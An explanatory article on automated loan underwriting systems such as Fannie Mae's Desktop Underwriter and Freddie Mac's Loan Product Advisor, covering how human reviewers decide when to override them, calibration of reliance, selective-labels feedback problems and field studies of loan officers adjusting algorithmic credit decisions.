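# Explainability in automated loan underwriting: how human reviewers decide when to accept or challenge the system

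## What does an automated underwriting system decide, and what is left to people?

In loan underwriting, a lender judges how likely an applicant is to repay and decides whether to lend, how much and at what price. Lenders now do much of this work with automated underwriting systems, software that takes the data in a loan application and returns a score, a recommendation or a decision. Lenders often let a person, the reviewer, accept or change the result. The reviewer may be an underwriter, who assesses files, or a loan officer, who also deals with the applicant. Explainability is the extent to which reviewers can find out why the system returned a particular result. They need this to tell which results to challenge.

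How much a reviewer can decide depends on how much the system decides. In American mortgage lending, automated underwriting systems decide less than their name suggests. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, and each offers lenders a system to check whether a loan qualifies for sale. Fannie Mae's is Desktop Underwriter (DU) and Freddie Mac's is Loan Product Advisor (LPA). Both companies publish their rules, so it is possible to follow an application through in some detail.

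### One application, from data entry to signature

When a couple apply for a mortgage on their first house, the lender's staff enter their income, debts and savings, along with the loan terms, and order a credit report. Fannie Mae's *General Information on DU* (2021) requires both steps before the lender submits the file. In 2024 Fannie Mae required a report that merged three credit files and included "trended" data, meaning the borrower's monthly balances, minimum payments and actual payments. This requirement may change, as *Pulte's FHFA to ease credit data rule for Fannie, Freddie* (National Mortgage News, October 2026) reported that the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was about to relax its credit data rule.

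DU's model then assesses the risk that the couple will fall seriously behind. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) divides the model's features (its inputs) into two groups. Those from the credit report include late payments, the share of available card credit in use, bankruptcies, foreclosures and recent applications for credit. Those from the application include the size of the down payment, the savings left after closing, the ratio of debt payments to income and the type of property. A payment that was 30 days late within the last three months signals more risk than one from several years ago. A large down payment can offset weaknesses elsewhere, while a high debt-to-income ratio does the most harm when combined with other high-risk factors. The guide shows whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but not how much weight it has. A reviewer cannot infer the result from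 any single factor, because the same debt ratio may be decisive in one application and barely matter in another.

Early versions of DU relied heavily on the applicant's FICO score, the general-purpose credit score from the Fair Isaac Corporation. According to Fannie Mae's *Trended Credit Data Improves DU Risk Assessment*, Fannie Mae replaced that score in 2000 with its own assessment, modeled directly on Fannie Mae loans. Later versions can also use 12 months of bank-account records to assess how a borrower manages cash, but can use the result only in the borrower's favor.

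Fixed policy rules apply alongside the risk model. Fannie Mae caps the debt-to-income ratio at 50% for loans that go through DU, with exceptions for particular transactions. For manually underwritten loans, the cap is 36%, or up to 45% if the borrower meets set requirements for credit score and reserves. A couple with a ratio of 51% would normally fail the DU rule even if the model rated them low-risk. Lenders also add their own rules. The lender UHM, for instance, requires a favorable LPA result for one Freddie Mac product and forbids manual underwriting for it. Such additions seem to be common. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021) noted in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that lenders often impose tougher standards than the automated systems do.

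DU combines the risk assessment and the eligibility rules into a recommendation and gives it to the underwriter with a findings report. The lender still has to approve or decline the application. Fannie Mae tells lenders to use "prudent underwriting judgment", to confirm the data they submitted, and to look for damaging or contradictory information that DU never analyzed. In its example, DU fails to detect a foreclosure that appears in the credit report, and the lender must catch it and work out whether the loan still complies. DU also does not check whether the loan is lawful.

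Loan underwriting involves a score, a recommendation and a decision, which are easily confused. The score is a number, such as an estimated 4% chance of default. Thresholds and policy rules turn the score into a category, which is the recommendation. The lender makes the decision and is responsible for it. For mortgages, the recommendation covers only whether Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would buy the loan on the system's terms, which is a narrower question than whether to lend. A lender that plans to keep the loan on its own books might reasonably depart from the recommendation.

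### The recommendation classes

DU sorts loans into four classes and LPA into two. The meanings below are based on Fannie Mae's *Approve/Eligible Recommendations* (2015), *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) and *Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), and on the Freddie Mac guide text that Homebuyer.com reprints in *Freddie Mac Guidelines*.

| Class | Meaning | What the lender can do next |
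|---|---|---|
| DU: Approve/Eligible | Credit risk and eligibility both pass | Sell the loan once it meets all conditions |
| DU: Approve/Ineligible | Credit risk passes, eligibility fails | Correct or change the application and resubmit; otherwise possibly underwrite by hand |
| DU: Refer with Caution | Credit risk is too high for a DU loan | Check the data and resubmit; otherwise underwrite by hand, if the product allows it |
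| DU: Out of Scope | DU cannot assess this kind of loan | Use another route |
| LPA: Accept | Risk class is favorable | Sell the loan if it meets Freddie Mac's other requirements |
| LPA: Caution | Risk class is unfavorable | Underwrite by hand before any sale |

The classes also affect who pays for a mistake. A lender that sells a mortgage makes contractual promises about its quality ("representations and warranties"), and may have to buy the loan back if they prove false. An Approve/Eligible result can release the lender from some of these promises, and Freddie Mac's Accept does much the same. The other two DU classes in which the system assesses the loan do not. A reviewer who approves a loan after Refer with Caution therefore exposes the lender to more buyback risk than one who follows an Approve/Eligible result. This probably discourages such approvals, whatever anyone thinks of the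 model, and may be part of the reason for rules like UHM's.

An unfavorable class is not always final. Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* describes a Caution as "not rejection". Since October 2024, LPA has returned extra messages on some conventional loans that come close to passing, where a reasonable change to income, down payment or reserves could help. Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ* says that acting on the message makes an Accept more likely but does not guarantee it. It adds that a record of rent payments or healthy cash flow can also turn a Caution into an Accept. In such cases, the first result depended as much on what the lender had submitted as on the borrower.

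### Three divisions of labor

Lenders divide decisions between software and staff in roughly three ways. Under full automation, the system makes every decision and nobody looks at the file. Under referral, the system decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a person. A case might be referred because the score is near the cutoff or because the applicant has a thin file, which means too little credit history to support a confident prediction. Under the third arrangement, a person decides every case, using the system's output as advice.

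Mortgages nominally belong to the last arrangement, but in practice they resemble referral. Freddie Mac's risk class "establishes the extent of underwriting required," so a person handles every file but has to underwrite it from scratch only if the class is Caution. *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reported that laws and regulators still look for a responsible person. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade body, also recommends human oversight in a white paper described in *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026).

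There appears to be no reliable public count of how loans divide among the three arrangements. *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), from the nonprofit research center FinRegLab, gives the nearest figure. It reported that machine-learning models "assessed and effectively decided" applications from tens of thousands of consumers and small business owners each week. That figure is five years old, covers only one family of models, and does not separate files that nobody opened from those where a reviewer agreed with the model.

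### Overriding the system and relying on it

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation, either by approving a loan the system would refuse or by refusing one it would approve. Correcting a wrong income figure and resubmitting the file is not an override, because the recommendation itself then changes. Approving a loan by hand after a Refer with Caution is an override under Fannie Mae's description of that class as an unacceptable level of risk, but it might count as completing a referral under Freddie Mac's softer wording. Anyone comparing override rates between lenders would need to know how each lender counts these approvals.

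Fannie Mae's rules give some idea of when an override is justified. After a Refer with Caution, a lender may consider underwriting the loan by hand if serious errors in the credit report led to that result or if extenuating circumstances caused the bad credit, provided that the product allows it. Reviewers usually learn of such circumstances through soft information, meaning facts from conversations, documents or visits that are not in the model's data. An applicant who missed payments during a hospital stay and has paid on time ever since may have the same credit file as one who simply stopped paying. Soft information can also count against an applicant, for instance when a loan officer hears that the overtime included in the stated income is about to end.

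Whether an override is good depends on whether the system was right. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer may distrust a system and follow it anyway because overriding it means paperwork. They also point out that a high rate of agreement with a system is weak evidence of appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time without distinguishing good outputs from bad. Of the 22 experiments in their review, 20 used novices, so this research offers only indirect evidence about working underwriters.

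If a borrower with an estimated 10% risk of default does default, that does not make the estimate wrong, and approving the loan may still have been the right choice. The "right" output therefore has to mean the better choice given what anyone could have known at the time.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

"Calibrated" can describe a system's probabilities or a reviewer's reliance on the system. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the loans with a predicted 10% default risk do default. Reliance is calibrated when the reviewer accepts output that is likely to be right and challenges output that is likely to be wrong. A lender can have calibrated probabilities without calibrated reliance.

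Suppose a lender gains $2,000 on each loan a borrower repays and loses $8,000 on each default. It breaks even when 2,000 × (1 − p) = 8,000 × p, which gives a default risk p of 20%, so it should approve anyone below that. The system gives each of 1,000 applicants a score of 10% and recommends approving them all. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 100 of them would default. But 200 of the files contain a letter, which the model doesn't use, suggesting that the applicant's employer is in trouble. The default rate is 30% (60 people) among those 200 applicants and 5% (40 people) among the other 800.

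Three reviewers working from the same calibrated score can earn the lender different amounts. One who approves all thousand applicants earns it $1.0 million. One who reads the letters and refuses those 200 applicants earns it $1.2 million. A third also refuses 200, but on hunches unrelated to repayment, and earns it $0.8 million. On average, the third reviewer turns away 160 sound applicants and approves 160 risky ones, which is both under-reliance and over-reliance. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), an early experimental paper, similarly suggests that showing people the system's confidence in each prediction could help them calibrate their trust, but that whether joint decisions improve might depend on whether the person knows something that makes up for the system's errors.

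Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that reviewers can still go wrong when they combine a calibrated score with their own impression of the file. Suppose the example also includes a second thousand applicants, all with a score of 15%. Half of them worry the reviewer and would default at a rate of 18%; the other half would default at 12%. The average is 15%, so the score is again calibrated. The model may already have counted whatever worries the reviewer in this group. The best policy is now to refuse the worrying applicants with a score of 10%, whose true risk is 30%, and approve those with a score of 15%, whose true risk is 18%. Hardly any reviewer would do that, because a lower risk score should be more reassuring.

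The theorem proves that, for a broad class of payoffs, there are populations in which a rational person, whose trust rises with the system's stated confidence, can never decide optimally from calibrated confidence values. The problem disappears if the system's confidence is "aligned" with the person's own, which means roughly that the outcome becomes more likely as both rise together. The proof doesn't establish how often real loan files resemble these populations, which is an empirical question.

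Some experimental evidence suggests that alignment matters. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game with help from an AI model whose degree of alignment the experimenters could set. Players tended to do better when alignment was higher. Calibrating the model's confidence values with respect to the players' own confidence, rather than only overall, raised both alignment and results. A theoretical follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), found that perfect alignment can also help people learn more quickly how best to use the system. It is unclear how much of this applies to underwriters. A loan may take years to go bad, so a reviewer has far less opportunity to learn when to trust the score.

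### Who an explanation is for

If reviewers cannot tell from the score alone when to depart from it, an explanation might help. But an explanation of a credit model's output has three possible audiences. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused and what might change the decision, and United States law requires the lender to give reasons. The reviewer wants to know whether the output for a particular file is likely to be wrong. The validator, who tests models inside the lender, and the examiner, who inspects the lender for a regulator, want to know whether the model as a whole rests on sensible relationships, holds up as conditions change and treats groups of applicants fairly.

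Work on explainability in lending has served some audiences better than others. FinRegLab set out to test whether diagnostic tools help lenders show that a model is sound, manage the risk of discrimination, and give refused applicants individual reasons. None of those aims concerns the reviewer who must decide whether to accept or reject the system's recommendation on a single file.

An explanation written for one purpose doesn't necessarily serve another. LPA's message that a larger down payment might turn a Caution into an Accept is useful to a loan officer trying to get the application through, but it gives the officer no evidence on whether the Caution was a mistake.

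## Why is a decision without reasons hard to accept or challenge correctly?

Suppose a reviewer receives a recommendation to refuse a loan, with no reasons attached. The system has a good record, so the refusal is probably right. But the reviewer's job is to catch wrong refusals, and the record doesn't show whether this is one of them.

### Which refusals are wrong?

In a hypothetical example, a system refuses 1,000 applicants, and 100 of the refusals are wrong, meaning that lending would have been the better choice. The reviewer knows only the 10% error rate. If the reviewer overrides 100 refusals at random, this will correct about 10 errors and create about 90, so the total will rise from 100 to about 180. The reviewer would do better to accept every refusal, which corrects no errors but adds none.

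Now suppose the system gives reasons, and the reviewer uses them to mark 105 refusals as doubtful, perhaps because the main reason is a debt that the applicant seems to have paid off. Of the marked refusals, 60 are wrong and 45 are right, so about 57% are wrong, compared with 4.5% of the rest (40 of 895). Overriding all the marked refusals corrects 60 errors and creates 45, so the total falls only from 100 to 85, even though the reviewer found more than half of the errors.

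An error count also gives every error the same weight, whatever it costs the lender. Let b be the lender's average gain from a correct override, c its average loss from a mistaken one, and q the chance that the system's output is wrong. Overriding gains the lender money on average when q × b > (1 − q) × c, or q > c/(b + c). *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent rule, written in odds, for radiologists deciding whether a patient has a disease.

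If reversing a wrong refusal earns as much as reversing a right one loses, the threshold is 50% and the reviewer should override the marked group. But a bad loan usually costs more than a good one earns. If reversing a wrong refusal earns $1,000 and reversing a right one loses $4,000, the threshold is 80%. Overriding the marked group would then gain $60,000 and lose $180,000, so the reviewer shouldn't do it, even though the reasons help a lot in locating the errors. For approvals, if refusing a bad loan saves $4,000 and refusing a good one forgoes $1,000, the reviewer should override any approval with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A lender that also counted the harm to wrongly refused applicants would set a lower threshold for overriding refusals.

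Reviewers who aren't given reasons for a system's decisions may do worse at choosing which ones to challenge than if they picked at random. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Has the model already counted it?

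Reviewers usually override the system because something in the file concerns them, but the same thing may already have affected the score.

Suppose the system estimates an applicant's default risk at 20%, and the lender refuses anyone above 30%. The reviewer notices several recent overdrafts in the bank statements, which triple the odds of default among otherwise similar applicants. If the model did not use the overdrafts, the odds rise from 0.25 (one default for every four repayments) to 0.75. That is a risk of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%, so the reviewer should refuse. If the model used the overdrafts and weighed them properly, the risk is still 20%, and the reviewer should approve.

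The model's score often already reflects part of the fact. A model without bank data may still use card balances, and people who overdraw their accounts may also tend to run up their cards. If the part the model missed multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the risk is about 27% and approval is still right. The decision changes only if it multiplies them by more than about 1.7. A list of the model's features would therefore settle only the clearest cases. In others, the reviewer would also need to know how much the card balance contributed to the score and how strongly card balances correlate with overdrafts.

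Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved their diagnoses. The AI's probabilities didn't on average, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray. Their theoretical analysis showed that the AI's help would still be beneficial if radiologists only underweighted it, but that treating overlapping evidence as independent can make it harmful. Diagnoses did get worse when the AI was uncertain. The study measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists, so the numbers don't carry over to loan repayment. Still, an underwriter who uses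 the same credit report as a credit model seems open to the same error of treating the two judgments as independent.

Some evidence suggests that people use a model's predictions better when they know what information it uses. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, online participants could see an algorithm's predictions as they forecast demand for 20 products. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it worked. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and toward adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for what they alone knew, which reduced error by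 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much an algorithm's forecast should be adjusted to account for information the algorithm didn't use. The paper proves that, because human judgments contain random error, this produces more accurate predictions than asking people for their own forecast. But an underwriter can't answer the question well without knowing what information the algorithm did use.

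### What can experience teach?

Reviewers see too few results, and see them too late, for experience to easily make up for missing reasons. A reviewer who had overridden the system thousands of times and seen every result would learn which doubts to trust, but real reviewers see far fewer. If a reviewer approves 40 applicants in a year against the system's advice, about 8 will default if their true default risk is 20%, and about 12 if it is 30%. Chance alone typically moves either count by two or three, so the reviewer could easily mistake one rate for the other, even after waiting years for the loans to end.

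A reviewer with four levels of confidence, using a system with ten risk bands, also has to learn the best decision for each of 40 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* proves that, in the worst case, the total loss from worse decisions made while learning grows at least with the square root of the product of the number of combinations and the number of cases. If the system's confidence is aligned with the reviewer's, the reviewer only has to find one risk cutoff for each of the four confidence levels. In tests on data from earlier experiments, algorithms that used this simplification learned faster in every task except predicting from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, which is probably the task most like lending.

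These proofs assume that the outcome becomes visible whatever the person decides. In lending, the decision determines whether the outcome can be observed, because an applicant who is refused a loan can't repay it or default on it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants. A system can therefore have an excellent record even if it rejects too many applicants who would have repaid, because the record covers only people who got loans.

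Statisticians can recover some of the missing information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate an algorithm's performance on all applicants under two conditions. Among people with the same recorded data, those approved and those refused must be equally likely to repay, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. Reviewers who act on soft information break the first condition, and a hard cutoff breaks the second. When the person deciding sees information that isn't in the data, the paper derives only a range of possible values for the algorithm's performance.

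*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between loan officers. If files reach officers at random, a lenient officer's loans show what happens when the kind of applicant a strict officer refuses gets a loan. The paper tested its methods on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known outcomes, hiding some of those outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated officers. A lender might do something similar, but an individual reviewer has far too few cases.

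### De Véricourt and Gurkan's model

De Véricourt and Gurkan showed in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023) that one-sided feedback can mislead even a rational reviewer. In their model, a machine advises a supervisor on a series of cases, and the supervisor decides whether to act in each one. Their example of acting is performing a biopsy; in lending, it would be granting the loan. The machine is either better or worse than the supervisor, who doesn't know which but holds a belief, defined as the probability that the machine is better.

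When the machine's recommendation agrees with the supervisor's own judgment, the supervisor follows it. When the two conflict, the supervisor follows the machine if fairly sure that it is better, and overrides it if fairly sure that it is worse. A supervisor who is less sure either acts only when both the recommendation and their own judgment favor acting, or acts when either does, depending on the costs and accuracies involved. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only after acting, and then updates their belief about the machine by Bayes' rule. After not acting, the supervisor leaves that belief unchanged, even though a case without a known outcome still holds some information about the machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this "verification bias".

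Learning can then fail in two ways. Suppose the machine is better than the supervisor but acting is seldom right, as with biopsies for a rare disease. A supervisor who trusts the machine acts only when it recommends acting, and so sees its false alarms but not the cases it correctly dismissed. Trust falls until the supervisor returns to personal judgment, acts in some cases where the machine recommended against it, and regains trust after seeing the results. This cycle repeats indefinitely. If the machine is worse than the supervisor but acting is usually right, the supervisor eventually settles on a belief about which is better, but that belief may be wrong.

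Approving a loan usually seems to be the right decision, since most borrowers repay. An example with invented accuracy figures shows how a reviewer's trust in a system can be misplaced. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 would repay. A better system would approve 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default. A worse one would approve 80% and 50%. The lender has the worse system, but the reviewer has come to trust it and follows it every time, approving 720 people who repay and 50 who default.

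Each repaid loan multiplies the odds that the system is the better one by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each default multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Between four and five repayments therefore cancel out one default, and the reviewer sees more than 14 for each default. The reviewer grows steadily more confident that the system is the better one, when it is actually the worse one. The outcomes of the 180 good applicants it refused would correct this belief, but the reviewer never sees them. A reviewer who started out skeptical would probably do better, because approving some applicants against the system's advice would show how often its refusals were wrong.

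De Véricourt and Gurkan also proved that learning succeeds if the supervisor sees every outcome or draws the right inferences from cases with no observed outcome. In the illustration, the better system would refuse 160 of the 1,000 applicants and the worse one 230, so a fully rational reviewer would treat the refusal rate alone as evidence of which system the lender has.

A supervisor can keep overriding a machine without being prejudiced against it. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), de Véricourt suggested that distrust, the usual explanation for persistent overriding, may not be the only cause. When the model does include a bias against the machine, the supervisor gives the machine's mistakes too much weight. Enough of this bias prevents the supervisor from settling on a worse machine, but it can also lead them to permanently reject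 a better one.

The model's central assumption fits lending well, because granting a loan reveals whether the borrower repays and refusing it doesn't. Other assumptions fit less well:

- The supervisor learns each result before the next case, whereas a loan can take years to go bad.
- The machine never changes, whereas lenders update their systems.
- The supervisor knows how accurate a better or a worse machine would be, which an underwriter generally doesn't.
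- The supervisor always hears the result after acting, whereas an underwriter may never hear about a loan again once the lender has sold it.

Most of these differences make learning harder for underwriters than for the supervisor in the model. But a lender can pool the results of all its reviewers, and may sometimes find out whether people it refused later repaid another lender.

The model doesn't include reasons, so it can't show that reasons would solve the problem, and another theoretical result suggests that they might not be enough. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a machine and a person learning together how best to share decisions. If they have the same information and understand each other's options, their losses while learning grow only slowly with the number of rules that the machine might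 use. Going from 100 possible rules to 10,000 raises those losses by a factor of about 1.4. The same increase raises the worst-case losses by a factor of ten if the person has private information, or if neither can tell what the other would have done differently. In the worst case, a reviewer who has soft information could therefore still find even a perfectly transparent credit model hard to work with.

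### Four kinds of error

A refusal without reasons looks the same whatever is wrong with it. The table lists four kinds of error a reviewer might catch, with invented examples.

| Kind of error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The credit report includes a debt that belongs to someone with the same name | The data the system used, next to the applicant's documents |
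| Missing fact | The applicant missed payments during a hospital stay and has since recovered | Knowing what the system didn't take into account |
| Faulty logic | The model treats several credit checks in one week as a sign of distress, when the applicant was comparing mortgage offers | How much each feature moved the score |
| Changed conditions | The model learned from years when the town's main employer was still open | Recent defaults compared with predictions, and the age of the training data |

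Each kind of error also calls for a different response. The reviewer should correct a wrong input and resubmit the file. A missing fact may justify an override. Faulty logic will affect other files too, so the reviewer should deal with the current case and also report the fault to the people who maintain the model. Changed conditions may call for a new cutoff or a new model, but they are hard to notice for a reviewer who looks at one file at a time.

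Reasons for a single decision would help reviewers most with wrong inputs and faulty logic, since the reasons may include the bad number or odd inference. They can't include a fact the system never had, so the reviewer has to notice that it is missing. The reviewer can do this only if the reasons are complete enough that an omission suggests the system didn't consider the fact.

An unexplained override is just as hard to judge. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders who override predictions that the system has flagged as uncertain. A lender who approves an applicant against the model's advice may be adding context the model lacks, especially when it has little data on the applicant's group. But prejudice may be the reason a lender refuses someone the model favored. If the file records only the final decision, a manager can't tell whether the override reflects good judgment or bias.

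### When is a good track record enough?

A reviewer with nothing to add doesn't need reasons from a system that has a good track record and calibrated probabilities. The reviewer can approve applicants below the cutoff and refuse those above it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* draws on earlier proofs that a simple cutoff is the best policy when the decision depends only on the system's probability and that probability is calibrated. But then the reviewer isn't improving the decisions, and the lender could automate them. The argument also holds only if the inputs are right, conditions haven't changed, and the lender checked calibration on the whole range of applicants rather than only on those it approved.

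The argument fails when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that trusting a calibrated score more as it rises can rule out the best decisions, even when the score is exactly right for the recorded data. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a broader result in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose a person and a system both give calibrated probabilities, and a fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities into a yes or a no, perhaps by averaging them or following whichever is more confident. Unless the rule almost always follows the same party, the combined decisions will in some situations be less accurate than either party's alone.

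Even high confidence isn't a safe reason to override the system. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that each of 100 applicants will repay, and is calibrated, so five of them default. The system predicts that eight will default, including the five who do. The choice between following the reviewer and following the system matters only for those eight applicants, and the reviewer is right about just three of them, despite being right about 95 of the 100 overall.

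As an exception to Peng and colleagues' theorem, a calibrated person who is completely certain can safely override the system. A reviewer can't be certain that a borrower will repay, but can be certain that a debt belongs to someone else. A track record and a calibrated probability may therefore be enough if the reviewer can see the data and only has to catch plain mistakes of fact.

Calibrating the system to its reviewers is also a possible remedy, besides giving reasons. The theorem assumes that nobody knows how the two sets of predictions relate. A lender that recorded its reviewers' confidence before they saw the score, along with the eventual outcomes, could calibrate the system's probabilities separately for each level of reviewer confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* shows that this is enough for a rational reviewer who uses the score in the natural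 way to be able to make the best decisions. But the outcomes would again be missing for everyone the lender refused.

A lender could also keep the two judgments apart by letting the system decide some files and giving others to a reviewer who doesn't see the score. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that most of their cases were best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information, many more patients would have been better off with a radiologist using the AI.

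## Do people who override the system make better loans?

People who override the system sometimes make better loans, mainly when they know something about the borrower that the system doesn't. Algorithms have outperformed people who underwrite alone, but people can improve on an algorithm's recommendation in some cases, unless their own incentives interfere. Only some of the field evidence concerns overrides. The rest compares loans underwritten by a person with loans underwritten by a machine, which shows how well each does alone but not whether the person could tell when the machine was wrong.

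### People and algorithms working separately

In 2013, a large American auto lender began randomly assigning each loan application, with equal odds, to a human underwriter or to an automated system that made the whole decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

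In slides presented in 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported that about 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The loans that people underwrote earned a profit of 26.4%, and the loans that the machine underwrote earned 2.7 percentage points more. About 23.5% of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, and the default rate on the machine's loans was 1.6 points lower. Many loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues used a model to predict their outcomes. Among the 82,468 loans that had finished, the profit gap was similar, at 2.8 points.

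In the 2021 figures, the machine's lead was 4.1 points for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points for the quarter with the highest. According to the published paper, people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans.

Pay may explain part of the gap. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, reports that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly compensation based on how their loans performed. The lender had to outbid rivals for each loan, and it required a higher interest rate from risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved a cluster of risky loans just below that threshold, at lower rates than the machine charged. In that range, the machine's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within 36 months.

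Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If they are, the wider gap on those loans would partly reflect incentives rather than ability. Indarte also notes that data on rejected applicants would help confirm that the lender assigned files at random.

Separate evidence suggests that people struggle with large amounts of data. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers worked without an algorithm. A 2020 version of the paper covers more than 30,000 loans. Liu trained a model to predict repayment, then simulated reallocating each month's loans so that the largest went to the borrowers with the lowest predicted risk. Profit rose by at least 38% in the simulation. The model found 147 variables that helped predict repayment, while individual officers used between 25 and 56.

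The officers focused on a few figures that stood out, such as a sharp drop in cash flow. These were real warning signs, since 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 15.8% of those who didn't. But the officers overreacted and lent these borrowers too little. They also treated the figures as "red flags" that showed them where to seek soft information, for instance by phoning the borrower or the borrower's family. The part of their decisions that the recorded data couldn't explain strongly predicted repayment, which suggests that the calls were useful.

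### People adjusting an algorithm's recommendation

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, observed overrides directly at another small-business lender in China. The lender's AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then randomly assigns each application to a loan officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision.

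The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The system had recommended refusing 61% of them. The lender earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan it would have earned by following the system. But the officers' changes reduced profit on 43% of the loans.

Much of the gain seems to come from lending more. The officers' average credit limit was 161,846 yuan, 27% above the system's 126,947, and they charged 14.5% interest instead of the 18.2% the system recommended. Profit per yuan of approved credit therefore fell. That trade-off might suit a lender with plenty of money to lend but not one with limited funds.

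The estimate of what the system would have earned is also open to question. Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects that the estimate assumes borrowers are as likely to default on the system's terms as on the officer's. If an officer doubles the recommended loan and the borrower can't keep up with the larger payments, the calculation assumes the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it understates the harm from the officer's decision.

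The sample also leaves out every application an officer refused. Chen and colleagues report that officers rarely refuse applicants whom the system approves. Liu asks for the actual count, and suggests a share below 5% would matter little but 20% to 30% would call for stronger caveats.

The study's average result may be less useful than its findings on when officers do well. Their contribution to profit was higher by 0.46% of the amount lent when their notes mentioned support from the borrower's family, and by 0.44% when the notes explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. It was lower by 1.0% when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, and by 0.7% when the officer lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. Liu thinks the soft-information results are probably too favorable, because officers approve the applicants they have heard good things about and the data omit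 the rest.

In July 2024 the lender changed how it evaluated officers, giving the default rate of their loans the same weight as the number they approved. The hometown effect shrank from −1.6% to −0.3%, and the benefit associated with family support rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, but the effect of lagging behind colleagues worsened from −0.6% to −0.9%. These figures compare two halves of a year, so other changes may have contributed.

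*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment on giving lenders the right to override the system. The 428 lenders were trade creditors (suppliers that let business customers pay later), and all used machine-generated credit scores from the same company. Half received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers.

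The improvement came entirely from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for other private firms or for public ones. Where lenders faced strong competition for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more future orders, so they may have chosen to accept a worse default record in exchange for more sales. Costello sits on the advisory board of the company that supplied the scores. Trade credit is also tied to the sale of goods, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary loans.

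LendingClub, an American online lending platform, randomly selected some borrowers for verification by staff after an algorithm had set their interest rates, even when its rules didn't require it. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared borrowers from 2007 to 2020 who had identical recorded credit profiles. Those whom staff verified paid higher rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. A higher rate can itself cause default, so the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate that effect from better detection of risk. They concluded that the increases mostly reflected better detection.

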